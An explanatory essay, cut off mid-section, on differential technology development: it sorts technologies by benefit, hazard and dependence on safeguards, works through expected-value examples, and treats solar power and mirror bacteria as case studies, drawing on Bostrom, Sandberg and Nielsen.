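# Sorting technologies by benefit and hazard, and deciding when safeguards must come before deployment

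## What the three-way sorting means and where it comes from

One way to sort technologies is to ask whether they do good, do harm, or do good only once people have some protection against them. Oral rehydration solution, a cheap mixture of water, sugar and salts, has saved millions of lives from diarrhoeal disease, according to FBK Magazine, which an Italian research foundation publishes. Its harms are slight. A new poison that lasted for decades in the environment would fairly obviously be bad on balance, and Sandberg uses such a toxin as his clear example in *Differential Technology Development*, a survey of attempts to steer the timing of inventions. Quantum computers are harder to place. They may do a great deal for chemistry and other sciences, but a powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that now protects bank accounts and state secrets. Whether the world should want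 one soon depends on whether people have already moved to encryption that it cannot break.

A *safeguard* is any device, method or institution that lowers the harm from another technology, and several safeguards together make up *safety infrastructure*. The rehydration mixture is a *nearly pure benefit* because its plausible harms are small compared with its benefits, even with no new safeguard. The toxin is a *nearly pure hazard* because its plausible harms outweigh its benefits with any safeguard now foreseeable. The quantum computer is a *safeguard-dependent technology* because it becomes worth deploying, or much more worth deploying, only once a named safeguard is in place.

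The class depends on three quantities: the benefit *b* of using the technology, the expected harm *h* of using it today, and the expected harm *s* of using it with the best safeguard now foreseeable. In the following examples, all three are measured on the same scale and *b* is 100. If *h* is 3, the technology is a nearly pure benefit. If *h* is 150 and *s* is 10, deployment today has a net loss of 50 and deployment with the safeguard has a net gain of 90, so the technology is safeguard-dependent in the strict sense. If *h* is 60 and *s* is 10, deployment today already has a net gain of 40, but the gain would be 90 with the safeguard, so the case for waiting depends on how long the safeguard will take. If even *s* is above 100, the technology is a nearly pure hazard, at least until someone thinks of a better safeguard.

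Some technologies fit none of the three classes. If *h* is 60 and no foreseeable safeguard would reduce it, for example, the technology is an ordinary mixed blessing, and nobody gains by waiting for a safeguard. The three classes simplify typologies that Bostrom, Sandbrink and others have drawn up since 2002, and are not themselves a named theory.

A technology can "arrive" through *development*, which makes a capability possible, or through *deployment*, which puts it to use at scale. The gap between the two can be wide for safeguards as well as for hazards. In the 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from using the weapon. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks, that fitting them lagged for many years, and that the codes may deliberately have been set to all zeros. If so, the locks gave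 very little protection even where they were installed.

### Two senses of order

The question "Which comes first?" can be about whether a single technology's benefits or harms appear first. Chlorofluorocarbons, used as refrigerants, provided decades of cheap cooling before anyone noticed that they thinned the ozone layer. With nuclear fission, the harms came first, since the bombs of 1945 preceded the power stations of the 1950s. This order affects politics a good deal, because when the benefits come early, a product gains users and investors before there is any evidence against it.

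The order can also concern two technologies, with the question being whether a safeguard arrives before the hazard it guards against. Early benefits do not guarantee that it will. Chlorofluorocarbons brought benefits before harms, but no replacement was at hand when the harms came to light. *Differential technology development* means changing the relative timing of technologies so that those that reduce risk arrive before those that raise it. The safeguard may have to arrive well before the hazard. An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message today and read it when a quantum computer becomes available, so new encryption adopted the day before would leave years of old secrets exposed.

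### From active shields to the urn of inventions

The practice predates its name. Sandberg suggests that the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period, may have made the earliest attempt when they spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make aggression impractical.

The modern form of the idea goes back to the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that would build objects molecule by molecule and might copy themselves. He feared that these replicators could cause harm by accident or be used in an attack, and he wanted defensive systems, which he called active shields, to be ready before the threats appeared.

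The philosopher Nick Bostrom cited Drexler's book in *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that gave the idea its name. He argued that an imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that with self-replicating machines a single breach could be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and possibly in what order. He therefore proposed delaying the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In nanotechnology, he wanted defences deployed before many independent powers could attack. In biotechnology, he wanted to advance vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless a responsible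 country made them.

Bostrom's other example of a technology to promote, superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human), is a less comfortable choice today. He argued that its dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Getting nanotechnology first, he argued, would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by helping people to copy human minds into computers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that the argument fails if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders. He also suspects that the answer depends on which danger is on people's minds, since in 2002 many worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI, and now it is the reverse. Still, he has come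 to find it at least plausible that using superintelligence for defence will prove essential. His objection suggests that the definition is not enough to sort technologies, because it is often hard to foresee which ones will be protective.

Bostrom returned to the question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Later writers often credit the book with the idea, although the 2002 paper already defines it. The book discusses the preferred order of arrival of powerful technologies and popularized the distinction between *state risks* and *step risks*. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk accumulates with the time spent in a situation, while a step risk comes from making a transition and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. Asteroid impacts are a state risk. If the chance of one were 0.1 per cent a year, the risk would be about 4.9 per cent over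 fifty years and about 9.5 per cent over a hundred. A step risk of 5 per cent stays at 5 per cent whether the transition takes one year or ten, unless somebody uses the time to make it safer.

The order of arrival matters because superintelligence, if it comes first and goes well, could help with later steps such as nanotechnology and end state risks such as asteroids. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive that step without such help and then still face superintelligence. Someone can prefer that superintelligence come first without wanting it soon. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that getting superintelligence early was desirable. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, reports that he later judged the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself, and that this was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer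 hardware was undesirable.

The best-known illustration of this sorting comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial technologies. Grey balls are moderately harmful or bring both benefit and harm, and humanity has drawn many white and grey balls. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Nuclear fission was a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make one, he argues, no government could have contained the discovery for long.

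Bostrom's white, grey and black balls do not match the three classes. The long-lived toxin is a nearly pure hazard but far from being a black ball, since it would not end civilisation. A black ball also need not be a nearly pure hazard. "By default" in Bostrom's definition refers to a world with limited policing, limited global governance and some people who would destroy everything if they could. He holds that a world which changed those conditions enough might survive the same invention. If the invention also had large benefits and such a change were foreseeable, the invention would be safeguard-dependent, though the safeguard would be extremely demanding.

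Bostrom acknowledges that the urn also fits badly with differential development, because nobody can choose which ball to draw first if every colour is a complete surprise. He therefore adds textures that give a clue to the colour, and strings between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. He then restates the principle that protective technologies should come before destructive ones or, failing that, as soon after them as possible. In the restatement he calls for slowing the *development* of dangerous technologies, whereas in the 2002 paper he wrote of slowing their *implementation*. This is a stronger demand because it also covers laboratory research.

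### The four categories of Sandbrink and colleagues

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), including Sandberg, wanted to introduce differential technology development to researchers and policymakers beyond a small community of specialists. They define it as influencing when technologies arrive, relative to one another, to make use of interactions between them that reduce risk. They sort technologies into four categories by their role in those interactions.

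*Risk-increasing technologies* create the danger. *Safety technologies* reduce the harm by modifying the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station and a permissive action link does for a warhead. *Defensive technologies* reduce the danger while leaving the risky technology as it is. *Substitute technologies* deliver the same benefit in a less dangerous way, such as clean energy in place of fossil fuels, or a vaccine that does not need a transmissible virus to carry it. The line between safety and defensive technologies is not sharp. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic technology of the car unchanged, but they could equally be called modifications of the car.

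The four categories describe a technology's role, while the three classes describe whether and when it is worth deploying. The risk-increasing category therefore includes both nearly pure hazards and safeguard-dependent technologies. The other three categories are all kinds of safeguard, though a substitute makes the dangerous technology less necessary rather than safer. A safeguard can also be dangerous. Bostrom in 2002 listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. In Nielsen's view, surveillance is itself safeguard-dependent, so somebody would have to find a way to prevent its abuse before using it to protect against anything else.

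### Why order could matter even if everything gets built

One objection is that if every technology comes sooner or later, the world will have to live with the dangerous ones regardless of the order in which they are developed. The premise is Bostrom's own *technological completion conjecture*. As Sandberg quotes it, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Sandberg concedes that this cannot be true of every possible machine, because there are far too many of them. But he finds some support for the claim about capabilities, because bans have a patchy record and there are many independent actors, any one of whom may go ahead when the others hold back.

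But the conjecture is only about what people will eventually be able to do, not the order or timing in which technologies arrive, and harm may happen along the way. Suppose that a weapon arrives in year 10 and a complete defence against it in year 30, and that each unprotected year carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk over those twenty years is about 18 per cent. If the defence arrives in year 15 instead, the risk is about 5 per cent, and if it arrives in year 9, there is none. People end up with the same two technologies in all three cases. The example assumes that a complete defence is possible. Bostrom states that differential development does not solve the problem on its own where protection is far harder to build than the weapon, or where attack keeps the advantage even once both are mature.

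It also assumes that the order in which technologies arrive can be changed, which is sometimes false. Telescopes, for example, had to wait for clear glass. But many other technologies develop slowly and independently, and Sandberg thinks their sequence is highly contingent. He offers two alternative histories. In one, vaccines or antibiotics come before long-range sea voyages, and the New World is spared its great epidemics. In the other, space rocketry comes before nuclear weapons, and humanity has at least some chance of having off-planet settlements that would survive a nuclear war.

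The vaccine case is the stronger of the two, though not quite as strong as Sandberg makes it. Nothing about shipbuilding prevented people from learning about immunity first, and he notes that Chinese sources document smallpox inoculation from 1549, with possible use centuries earlier. But smallpox inoculation would not have protected anyone from the other diseases the ships carried, and the people of the Americas would have needed access to whatever protection the Europeans had. Nielsen observes that a vaccine can serve as a weapon if one side withholds it. Inventing the safeguard would therefore not have been enough without also deploying it where the danger was.

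Rocketry would have needed a much longer lead. Germany's V-2 rocket flew in 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb, but that lead provided no protection. Establishing a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth would have required a lead of many decades, perhaps longer, and the same rockets could have carried nuclear warheads once fission weapons existed.

### Three things that "slower" can mean

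People who want a technology to come more slowly may want any of three things. They may want a different *order*, such as a good way to screen what customers print before desktop DNA printers arrive. They may want a more *gradual path*, so that early and limited uses give warning while there is still time to respond. It is natural to want this for gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Or they may only want a *later date*. People who would put off heritable editing of human embryos often want time for norms and institutions to form, and have no single invention in mind that has to come first.

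Order, timing and gradualness call for different actions. Someone who cares about order can speed up the screening and leave the printer alone, and would gain nothing from a delay that set both back by five years. Delay is less targeted, but it doesn't depend on guessing the right safeguard, because it leaves time for protective work that nobody has thought of yet. Gradualness helps with both order and timing, because a slow approach makes it more likely that a given safeguard is ready before the dangerous stage.

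Delaying deployment prolongs the losses a technology would prevent, but it also allows time to make the technology safer. The *background hazard* is the yearly rate of loss that continues during the delay, such as the deaths that a new medicine would have prevented. The *rate of safety progress* is the proportion by which further safety work lowers the risk of deployment each year. At a rate of 10 per cent, a risk of 5 per cent falls to 4.5 per cent after one year and to 4.05 per cent after two. People may also find out about hazards as time passes, which is called *learning by waiting*. *Learning by doing* is finding out about hazards by using the technology, as carmakers and regulators did from decades of road accidents. This stops when deployment stops, so a delay can also keep people from learning about hazards.

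A *release condition* is a stated test that a developer must pass, or a safeguard it must put in place, before deployment may go ahead or be extended. The delay lasts until the developer meets this condition. A five-year moratorium with no such condition ends after five years, whether or not anyone has built the safeguard.

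## Placing a technology in a class before it is deployed

Before anyone has used a technology at scale, its benefit, its harm and the harm that would remain with a safeguard are all estimates, and often poor ones. Six questions, taken in order, help to make them:

1. Who gains, and how soon?
2. What is the worst plausible harm?
3. Could people reverse it?
4. How many people could cause it?
5. Does the hazard follow from a defining feature of the technology?
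6. Would a safeguard change the verdict?

The safeguard comes last because nobody can say whether it is good enough without knowing what it has to prevent.

The relevant benefit is what a technology adds beyond what people could get some other way. The tenth effective treatment for a disease may add far less than the first, even if it works just as well. It also matters whether the people who benefit are the ones who would be harmed. Nielsen thinks markets are good at making products safer when the harm strikes customers quickly and visibly. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in the first year, other manufacturers rapidly learned to make much safer aircraft. He thinks markets do this badly when the harm is slow, is hard to measure, or falls on somebody other than the customer. Good sales are therefore weak evidence that a technology is a nearly pure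 benefit.

A harm is plausible if someone can describe how the technology would cause it and support each step with existing evidence, even if the harm is unlikely. Without the need for evidence, people could imagine a way for almost any invention to lead to catastrophe. To reverse a harm, people must notice it and be able to stop it. For example, a city can close an unsafe bridge the same day, but nobody can recall an organism that is breeding in the wild.

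The number of people who could cause the harm can matter more than how careful each of them is. If one laboratory has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a disastrous accident, the risk over thirty years is about 3 per cent. With a hundred such laboratories, it is about 95 per cent. Sandberg considers actions that have global effects even if only one actor takes them. If well-meaning actors decide separately, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead by mistake also approaches certainty as their number grows. With twenty groups, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a hazard acceptable, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64 per cent.

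A hazard that follows from a technology's defining feature will be present in every version of it, so engineers may be able to contain the hazard but can't remove it. Such a hazard is also easier to foresee. Sandberg notes that long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, people could tell it would be more destructive than conventional weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical reactions. The fire risk from a badly wired solar panel, by contrast, comes from the wiring, and a better electrician can remove it.

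The answer to the last question often depends on how long the safeguard would take.

### The basic test for waiting

The basic test is to wait if the expected harm that the safeguard removes exceeds the benefit forgone in the meantime.

Suppose a technology yields 10 units of benefit a year for the next 30 years, after which something better will replace it, and carries a 20 per cent chance of losing 500 units. The benefits add up to 300 and the expected harm is 100, so deploying now is worth 200. A safeguard that removes 80 per cent of the risk would cut the expected harm to 20. If the safeguard takes three years to build, waiting for it forgoes 30 units of benefit and avoids 80 units of expected harm, so the technology is worth 250. If it takes nine years, waiting forgoes 90 units to avoid the same 80, and the technology is worth only 190. Waiting is better than deploying now if the safeguard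 takes less than eight years to build.

Changing one input at a time can move the same technology into any of the classes:

| Change to the example | Deploy now | Deploy in 3 years with the safeguard | Longest wait worth accepting | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 250 | 8 years | Safeguard-dependent |
| Chance of the loss is 0.5 per cent | 297.5 | 269.5 | About 10 weeks | Nearly pure benefit |
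| Yearly benefit is 100 | 2,900 | 2,680 | About 10 months | Nearly pure benefit |
| Safeguard removes 5 per cent of the risk | 200 | 175 | 6 months | Ordinary mixed blessing |
| Loss is 5,000 | −700 | 70 | 10 years | Safeguard-dependent |
| Loss is 50,000 | −9,700 | −1,730 | None | Nearly pure hazard |

When the loss is 5,000, the basic test is not enough. The safeguard removes 800 units of expected harm, which is more than the technology's lifetime benefit, so by the test, waiting is better than deploying today however long the safeguard takes. But after ten years, the remaining benefit only equals the 200 units of expected harm that the safeguard leaves, so deploying any later is worse than never deploying. Anyone using the test therefore has to compare late deployment with no deployment as well as with deployment today. When the loss is 50,000, the safeguard would have to remove more than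 97 per cent of the risk to make deployment worthwhile, even if it were ready tomorrow.

Reversibility can matter as much as probability. If people could undo nine-tenths of the original loss of 500, the expected harm would be 10, and the safeguard would prevent 8 of that. Waiting even one year for the safeguard would then lose more in benefits than it prevented in harm.

In practice nobody will know that the chance of a loss is 20 per cent, so it is often easier to ask how wrong that estimate would have to be to change the decision. In the original example, a three-year wait gives up 30 units, and the safeguard saves 80 per cent of 500 units, or 400 units, multiplied by the chance of the loss. Waiting is therefore right whenever that chance is above 7.5 per cent. Two people who put it at 10 and 40 per cent should both choose to wait, even though they disagree a good deal about the technology.

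The example also depends on simplifying assumptions. One is that the benefits end on a fixed date, so every year of waiting is a year of benefits lost. If the technology would be useful for thirty years whenever it started, waiting would postpone the benefits without reducing them, and the harm would fall on people who needed the technology in the meantime. Another assumption is that the safeguard arrives all at once. A risk that falls continuously as safety work goes on requires a different calculation. Under the test, a 20 per cent chance of losing 500 also counts as no worse than a certain loss of 100. That is reasonable for losses people can absorb, but much less reasonable for a loss nobody would survive.

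### Solar power as a nearly pure benefit

Sandberg calls it fairly obvious that solar power is roughly positive, without going through the reasons. Answering the six questions leads to much the same conclusion. Electricity buyers benefit as soon as the panels are running, and so do people who would otherwise breathe smoke from a coal-fired power station. The plausible harms include installation accidents, pollution from mines and factories, habitat lost to large solar farms, and waste from discarded panels. Some of these could be serious for people nearby. But owners can take panels down, and panels don't spread by themselves. Millions of people could install panels badly, but each of them would endanger only a single building.

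These harms come from how people make, place and discard the equipment, not from turning sunlight into electricity. Recycling rules and wiring standards are worth having, but they don't change the class, because governments can introduce them while installation continues. It is also fair to worry that a country may come to depend on a foreign supplier, but the panels it has already installed will keep working if the supply stops.

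Much of the benefit of solar power depends on what it replaces. A solar farm that displaces coal does far more good than one that displaces a working hydroelectric dam. The second farm might be a poor investment, but that would not make it hazardous.

### Mirror bacteria as a nearly pure hazard

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because all of these molecules would have to flip at once, but a laboratory might be able to make one.

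In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) judged that the ability to create mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. The 38 authors worked in nine countries and published a 300-page technical report with the paper, according to JCVI, an American research institute. Some of them had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most at first doubted that the risks were serious. This makes them more persuasive than a group that had always opposed the work.

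They consider the benefits of mirror bacteria limited. Mirror molecules resist the normal processes that break down biological material, so they could serve as long-lasting drugs. Mirror bacteria might help manufacture these molecules, but chemists can make them in other ways.

Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out a mirror bacterium that invades many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. No mirror organism exists, so their argument relies on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria and mirror molecules. Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions should be able to grow on them too. Bacteria regularly get into animals through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally clears them, but it depends heavily on molecular shape.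 In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators of bacteria might be unable to consume them.

The harm from mirror bacteria would be very hard to reverse once they were spreading and evolving in the wild. At first very few teams could cause it, but others could copy the method. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* points out that procedures for legitimate researchers don't stop somebody who intends to release such an organism. The hazard also follows from a defining feature of the bacteria, because the reversed molecules that would make them mirror organisms would also hide them from immune systems and viruses.

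The question about safeguards separates a nearly pure hazard from a safeguard-dependent technology. Scientists could engineer a mirror bacterium to depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues reply that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, that several such dependencies would lower the chance of escape without eliminating it, and that accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories. Their more decisive objection is that a safe mirror bacterium would make an unsafe one easier to build, because engineers could remove the dependency with comparatively little work. This objection would hold even if the original laboratory never had an accident.

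Countermeasures after a release of mirror bacteria also look inadequate. Hanks, writing for The Debrief, quotes the technical report's assessment that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria might lower their numbers but had "little realistic prospect" of averting large and irreversible harm. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and some fields. Detection would help too, and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes a test based on light, though it would only show that the organism had arrived.

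Adamala and colleagues give no probability of catastrophe. Michael Kay, one of them, said there was too little information for a definitive estimate, IFLScience reported. The classification of mirror bacteria as a nearly pure hazard can still hold to some extent without one. Suppose mirror bacteria would add 300 units of benefit and the worst case would do 3 million units of harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst case would then cancel the whole benefit. If a safeguard removed 99 per cent of the risk, the chance without the safeguard would have to be 1 in 100 to cancel the benefit. Somebody who believed in such a safeguard, and who put the danger without it at 1 in 200, could consistently call mirror bacteria safeguard-dependent. The classification as a nearly pure hazard therefore depends less on the exact odds than on the argument that people could later remove the safeguards.

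### The disagreement over mirror bacteria

Researchers disagree more about the size of the danger than about whether to create mirror organisms. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) point out that mammals would have some defence. Some ordinary bacteria have capsules containing mirror-form amino acids, which can provoke antibodies, and a vaccine based on one such capsule did so too. But they think the stronger responses that depend on T cells would probably fail, and they still oppose making mirror organisms. According to KZ24's Russian-language news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules could help bacteria evade immunity but also hamper some of the ways they infect cells.

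Other researchers see larger benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Japan at which Professor Aoki presented possible products, including mirror silk and mirror antibodies that resist digestion. It adds that synthesising mirror life would greatly speed up work on them. If so, Adamala and colleagues may undervalue mirror bacteria by considering only whether each product can be made another way, and not how long that would take. Still, multiplying the benefit by ten in the example above only raises the break-even chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

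The harder dispute is about how much neighbouring research to restrict. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) called for people to bridge their divergent views. His laboratory in China is trying to build a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he describes the creation of whole mirror organisms as "far beyond the reach of present-day science". This differs less than it might seem from the estimate that they are at least a decade away. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, but they want to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome would be useful for making drugs but would also remove one of the obstacles to a mirror cell, so it lies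 close to any line regulators might draw.

By late 2026, official policy had moved towards prohibition but had not reached it. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of several listed ways. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms. The policy's stated reason is that there are clear cases in which the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks and nobody should do the research in any circumstance, which is close to the definition of a nearly pure hazard.

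The ban covers only federal money. According to another footnote, stopping all such research by American organisations would require new legislation. The policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight but does not require it, and warns that refusing may affect their future eligibility for funding. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Federal agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance on how they will apply the policy.

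Measures elsewhere are mostly softer. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, while the British funding agency UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse. KZ24 reports that RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a strategy in July 2026 to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the subject. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, noted that mirror life was still hypothetical that summer. Preventing it was nevertheless proving harder than the wide agreement against it would suggest.

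### Whether anyone can foresee enough

Solar power and mirror bacteria are easier to sort than most technologies. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the usual difficulty. Early on, people can change a technology cheaply but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. This problem, known as *Collingridge's dilemma*, applies to the six questions because people have to answer them when they know least about the technology.

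His remedy was to keep technologies flexible and introduce them in small steps, so that people could learn quickly from mistakes and correct them easily. That is good advice for solar power but not for mirror bacteria, because the first mistake with them might be permanent. Early classification therefore matters more when the harm is irreversible. If the harm is reversible, a wrong classification leads to some financial loss and injury before people correct it. If it is irreversible, people need to classify the technology correctly before deployment, or at least avoid classifying a hazardous technology as safe.

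Researchers can sometimes get better information about a dangerous technology without building it. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, advises against direct experiments and suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients instead. These bacteria would face the same mismatch with their food as mirror bacteria would in the wild, so the results would show how well mirror bacteria might grow there. Adamala and colleagues say that compelling evidence of safety would change their minds, and such experiments could supply some of it. This is one way around the dilemma, but it only works where researchers can find a harmless stand-in.

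People have a poor record of foreseeing how a technology will be used. Sandberg recalls that when Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether his gun would make war more terrible, Maxim said it would make war impossible. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that did not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it for their stealth bomber.

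Sandberg chose these two anecdotes because the forecasts failed, so they are weak evidence of how often forecasts fail in general. Maxim also had a financial interest in selling the gun. But Ellis's worry, which followed from how fast the gun fired, was correct. Maxim's mistake was about how governments would respond to the gun. Ufimtsev's censors faced a harder problem because his work became important only when engineers in another country combined it with an aircraft. Both mistakes were about something at least one step removed from the technology itself.

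Sandberg's conditions for reliable foresight fit this pattern. He thinks people can anticipate a technology's effects more easily when the risk comes from a defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly or under control. Research that makes a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible meets the first condition, since an accident or misuse would release exactly what the researchers set out to make. His example of improvement in small steps is large language models, the AI systems that produce text. It was very foreseeable that they would enable new kinds of scam, because they extend what earlier language software could do. Likewise, because the cost of reading DNA is falling steadily, people can predict that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible. His example of slow spread is car safety.

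These conditions help but don't guarantee that a hazard will be found before deployment. The chemical stability that made chlorofluorocarbons good refrigerants also let them reach the ozone layer, and for decades nobody drew the connection. A hazard that comes from a technology's defining feature is easier to find only if somebody looks in the right place. Mirror bacteria meet the first condition but not the others, because no half-mirrored organisms are already in use for people to study how they spread.

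### Nielsen's doubts about the categories

Even perfect knowledge of a technology's consequences might not be enough to classify it. Nielsen doubts that "beneficial" and "dangerous" are well enough defined, and he points to technologies that intelligent people confidently sort in opposite ways. A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, looks offensive because it can devastate another country and defensive because it discourages anyone from attacking first. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would have protected Americans, but many analysts argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. Brain–computer interfaces might help humans keep up with advanced AI, or might let companies and governments influence what people think.

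Part of this ambiguity comes from asking whether a device is defensive. The six questions are instead about what it would do in stated conditions. For example, a missile shield can't be classified in the abstract, but one can ask what would happen if a particular government built one while its rival had a given number of missiles. The answer might differ between countries and decades, and that is acceptable.

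This reply is limited because it requires people to predict how rival governments would respond, which is the kind of prediction Maxim got wrong. It also leaves open whose gains count. A shield that made Americans safer and everyone else less safe would be a benefit or a hazard depending on how one weighed the safety of each group, and better forecasts would not resolve that. Nielsen adds that relying on protective technologies moves power towards the people who build and control them. Someone who counts only lives saved will miss this drawback.

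Nielsen presents Bostrom as treating geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as obviously offensive, while others see it as a defence against global warming. But the passage Nielsen quotes warns only against forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically change the climate alone. If only a large coalition of states could operate a form of geoengineering, far fewer people could cause harm with it. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from classifying the whole field at once, when the important differences are between its forms. Classifying each form separately would still leave some disagreement, because the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that geoengineering could disrupt the Indian monsoon, and a coalition could do that too.

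Nielsen accepts that the effect of existing technologies on risk is often reasonably clear, as with flame-retardant building materials. Asbestos was once used as such a material, and he lists it elsewhere among products introduced as miraculous. The asbestos example supports his advice to repeat evaluations regularly and to get independent ones from people with different backgrounds. He also considers the temptation to give up on long-range foresight and deal only with problems that are imminent or that we can model well. That would be sensible for most reversible harms, but it offers little protection against a harm that is permanent by the time it is imminent.

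People can use the same list of questions and still disagree. Imperiale and Casadevall ask whether an experiment addresses a problem that must be solved to protect humanity from a significant threat, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether its risks can be minimised. They conclude that making mirror organisms fails this test. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, accuses them of supporting gain-of-function research on viruses, which he argues fails the same test. He also asks what the units of risk and benefit are supposed to be. That is a fair challenge to any calculation that weighs one against the other, including the one with 300 units and 3 million. Using numbers at least requires each side to state how bad and how likely it thinks the harm is, so that others can see where they disagree.

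### Technologies with many uses

Sandberg warns that foresight is especially unreliable for *general-purpose technologies*, which have many uses across society, because their effects are unpredictable and often mix good and bad. He cites the internet and encryption, whose overall value remains unsettled or deeply contested. It is usually better to sort the uses of such technologies one by one. Encryption that protects a hospital's records, for example, is a nearly pure benefit, and reaching that verdict doesn't require working out the net value of all encryption.

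Mirror-image biology also needs sorting by use. A mirror molecule that works as a drug may be highly beneficial, while a mirror organism that can reproduce is almost purely a hazard. The molecules also need sorting. Smithsonian magazine quotes Zhu's warning that some could be toxic, or so useful that they become pollutants. Mirror drugs last longer in the body because they resist breakdown, and they might persist in rivers for the same reason.

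Sorting by use only helps if people can allow one use without allowing the others. Suppose a technology has one use with a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 2, and another with a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 80. If regulators can permit only the first, the net benefit is 98. If permitting one means permitting both, it is 28. A way to separate the two uses would add 70, and would itself be a safeguard. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an attempt at this, since a company that checks its orders can supply a vaccine laboratory and refuse someone who is trying to assemble a pathogen.

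## Finding the safeguard and checking that it can come first

To find the safeguard a technology needs, it helps to list the steps that would lead to harm and ask which ones somebody could block. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers could have built a safeguard into the machine by making the pipes harder to break. Owners could have installed ammonia alarms, a defence that leaves the machine unchanged. Inspectors could have verified compliance by checking each installation against a standard. As Nielsen (2024) recounts in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the manufacturers instead substituted chlorofluorocarbons for the ammonia.

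Sandberg counts verification tools among the safety technologies, but an inspection, unlike a stronger pipe, makes nothing safer by itself. It shows other people whether somebody has put a safeguard in place, so it is useful only if there is a safeguard to look for and a penalty for not having it.

Safeguards other than surveillance can also create hazards. Chlorofluorocarbons stopped refrigerators from poisoning people but damaged the ozone layer, and the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced them turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. *Safety regulators*, a 2020 essay, adds that a technology that is safe today may become unsafe because later inventions can interact with it.

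### Five checks on a candidate

Sandberg takes three conditions from Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who asked in 2008 when a technological fix is likely to solve a social problem. One is that the safeguard should act directly on the cause of the harm. A vaccine does this because it prepares the body for the infection, whereas a hand-washing campaign works only if people change their habits. Sandberg gives the example of a technology that worries people because its effects are irreversible, where a simple way to undo those effects would clearly help.

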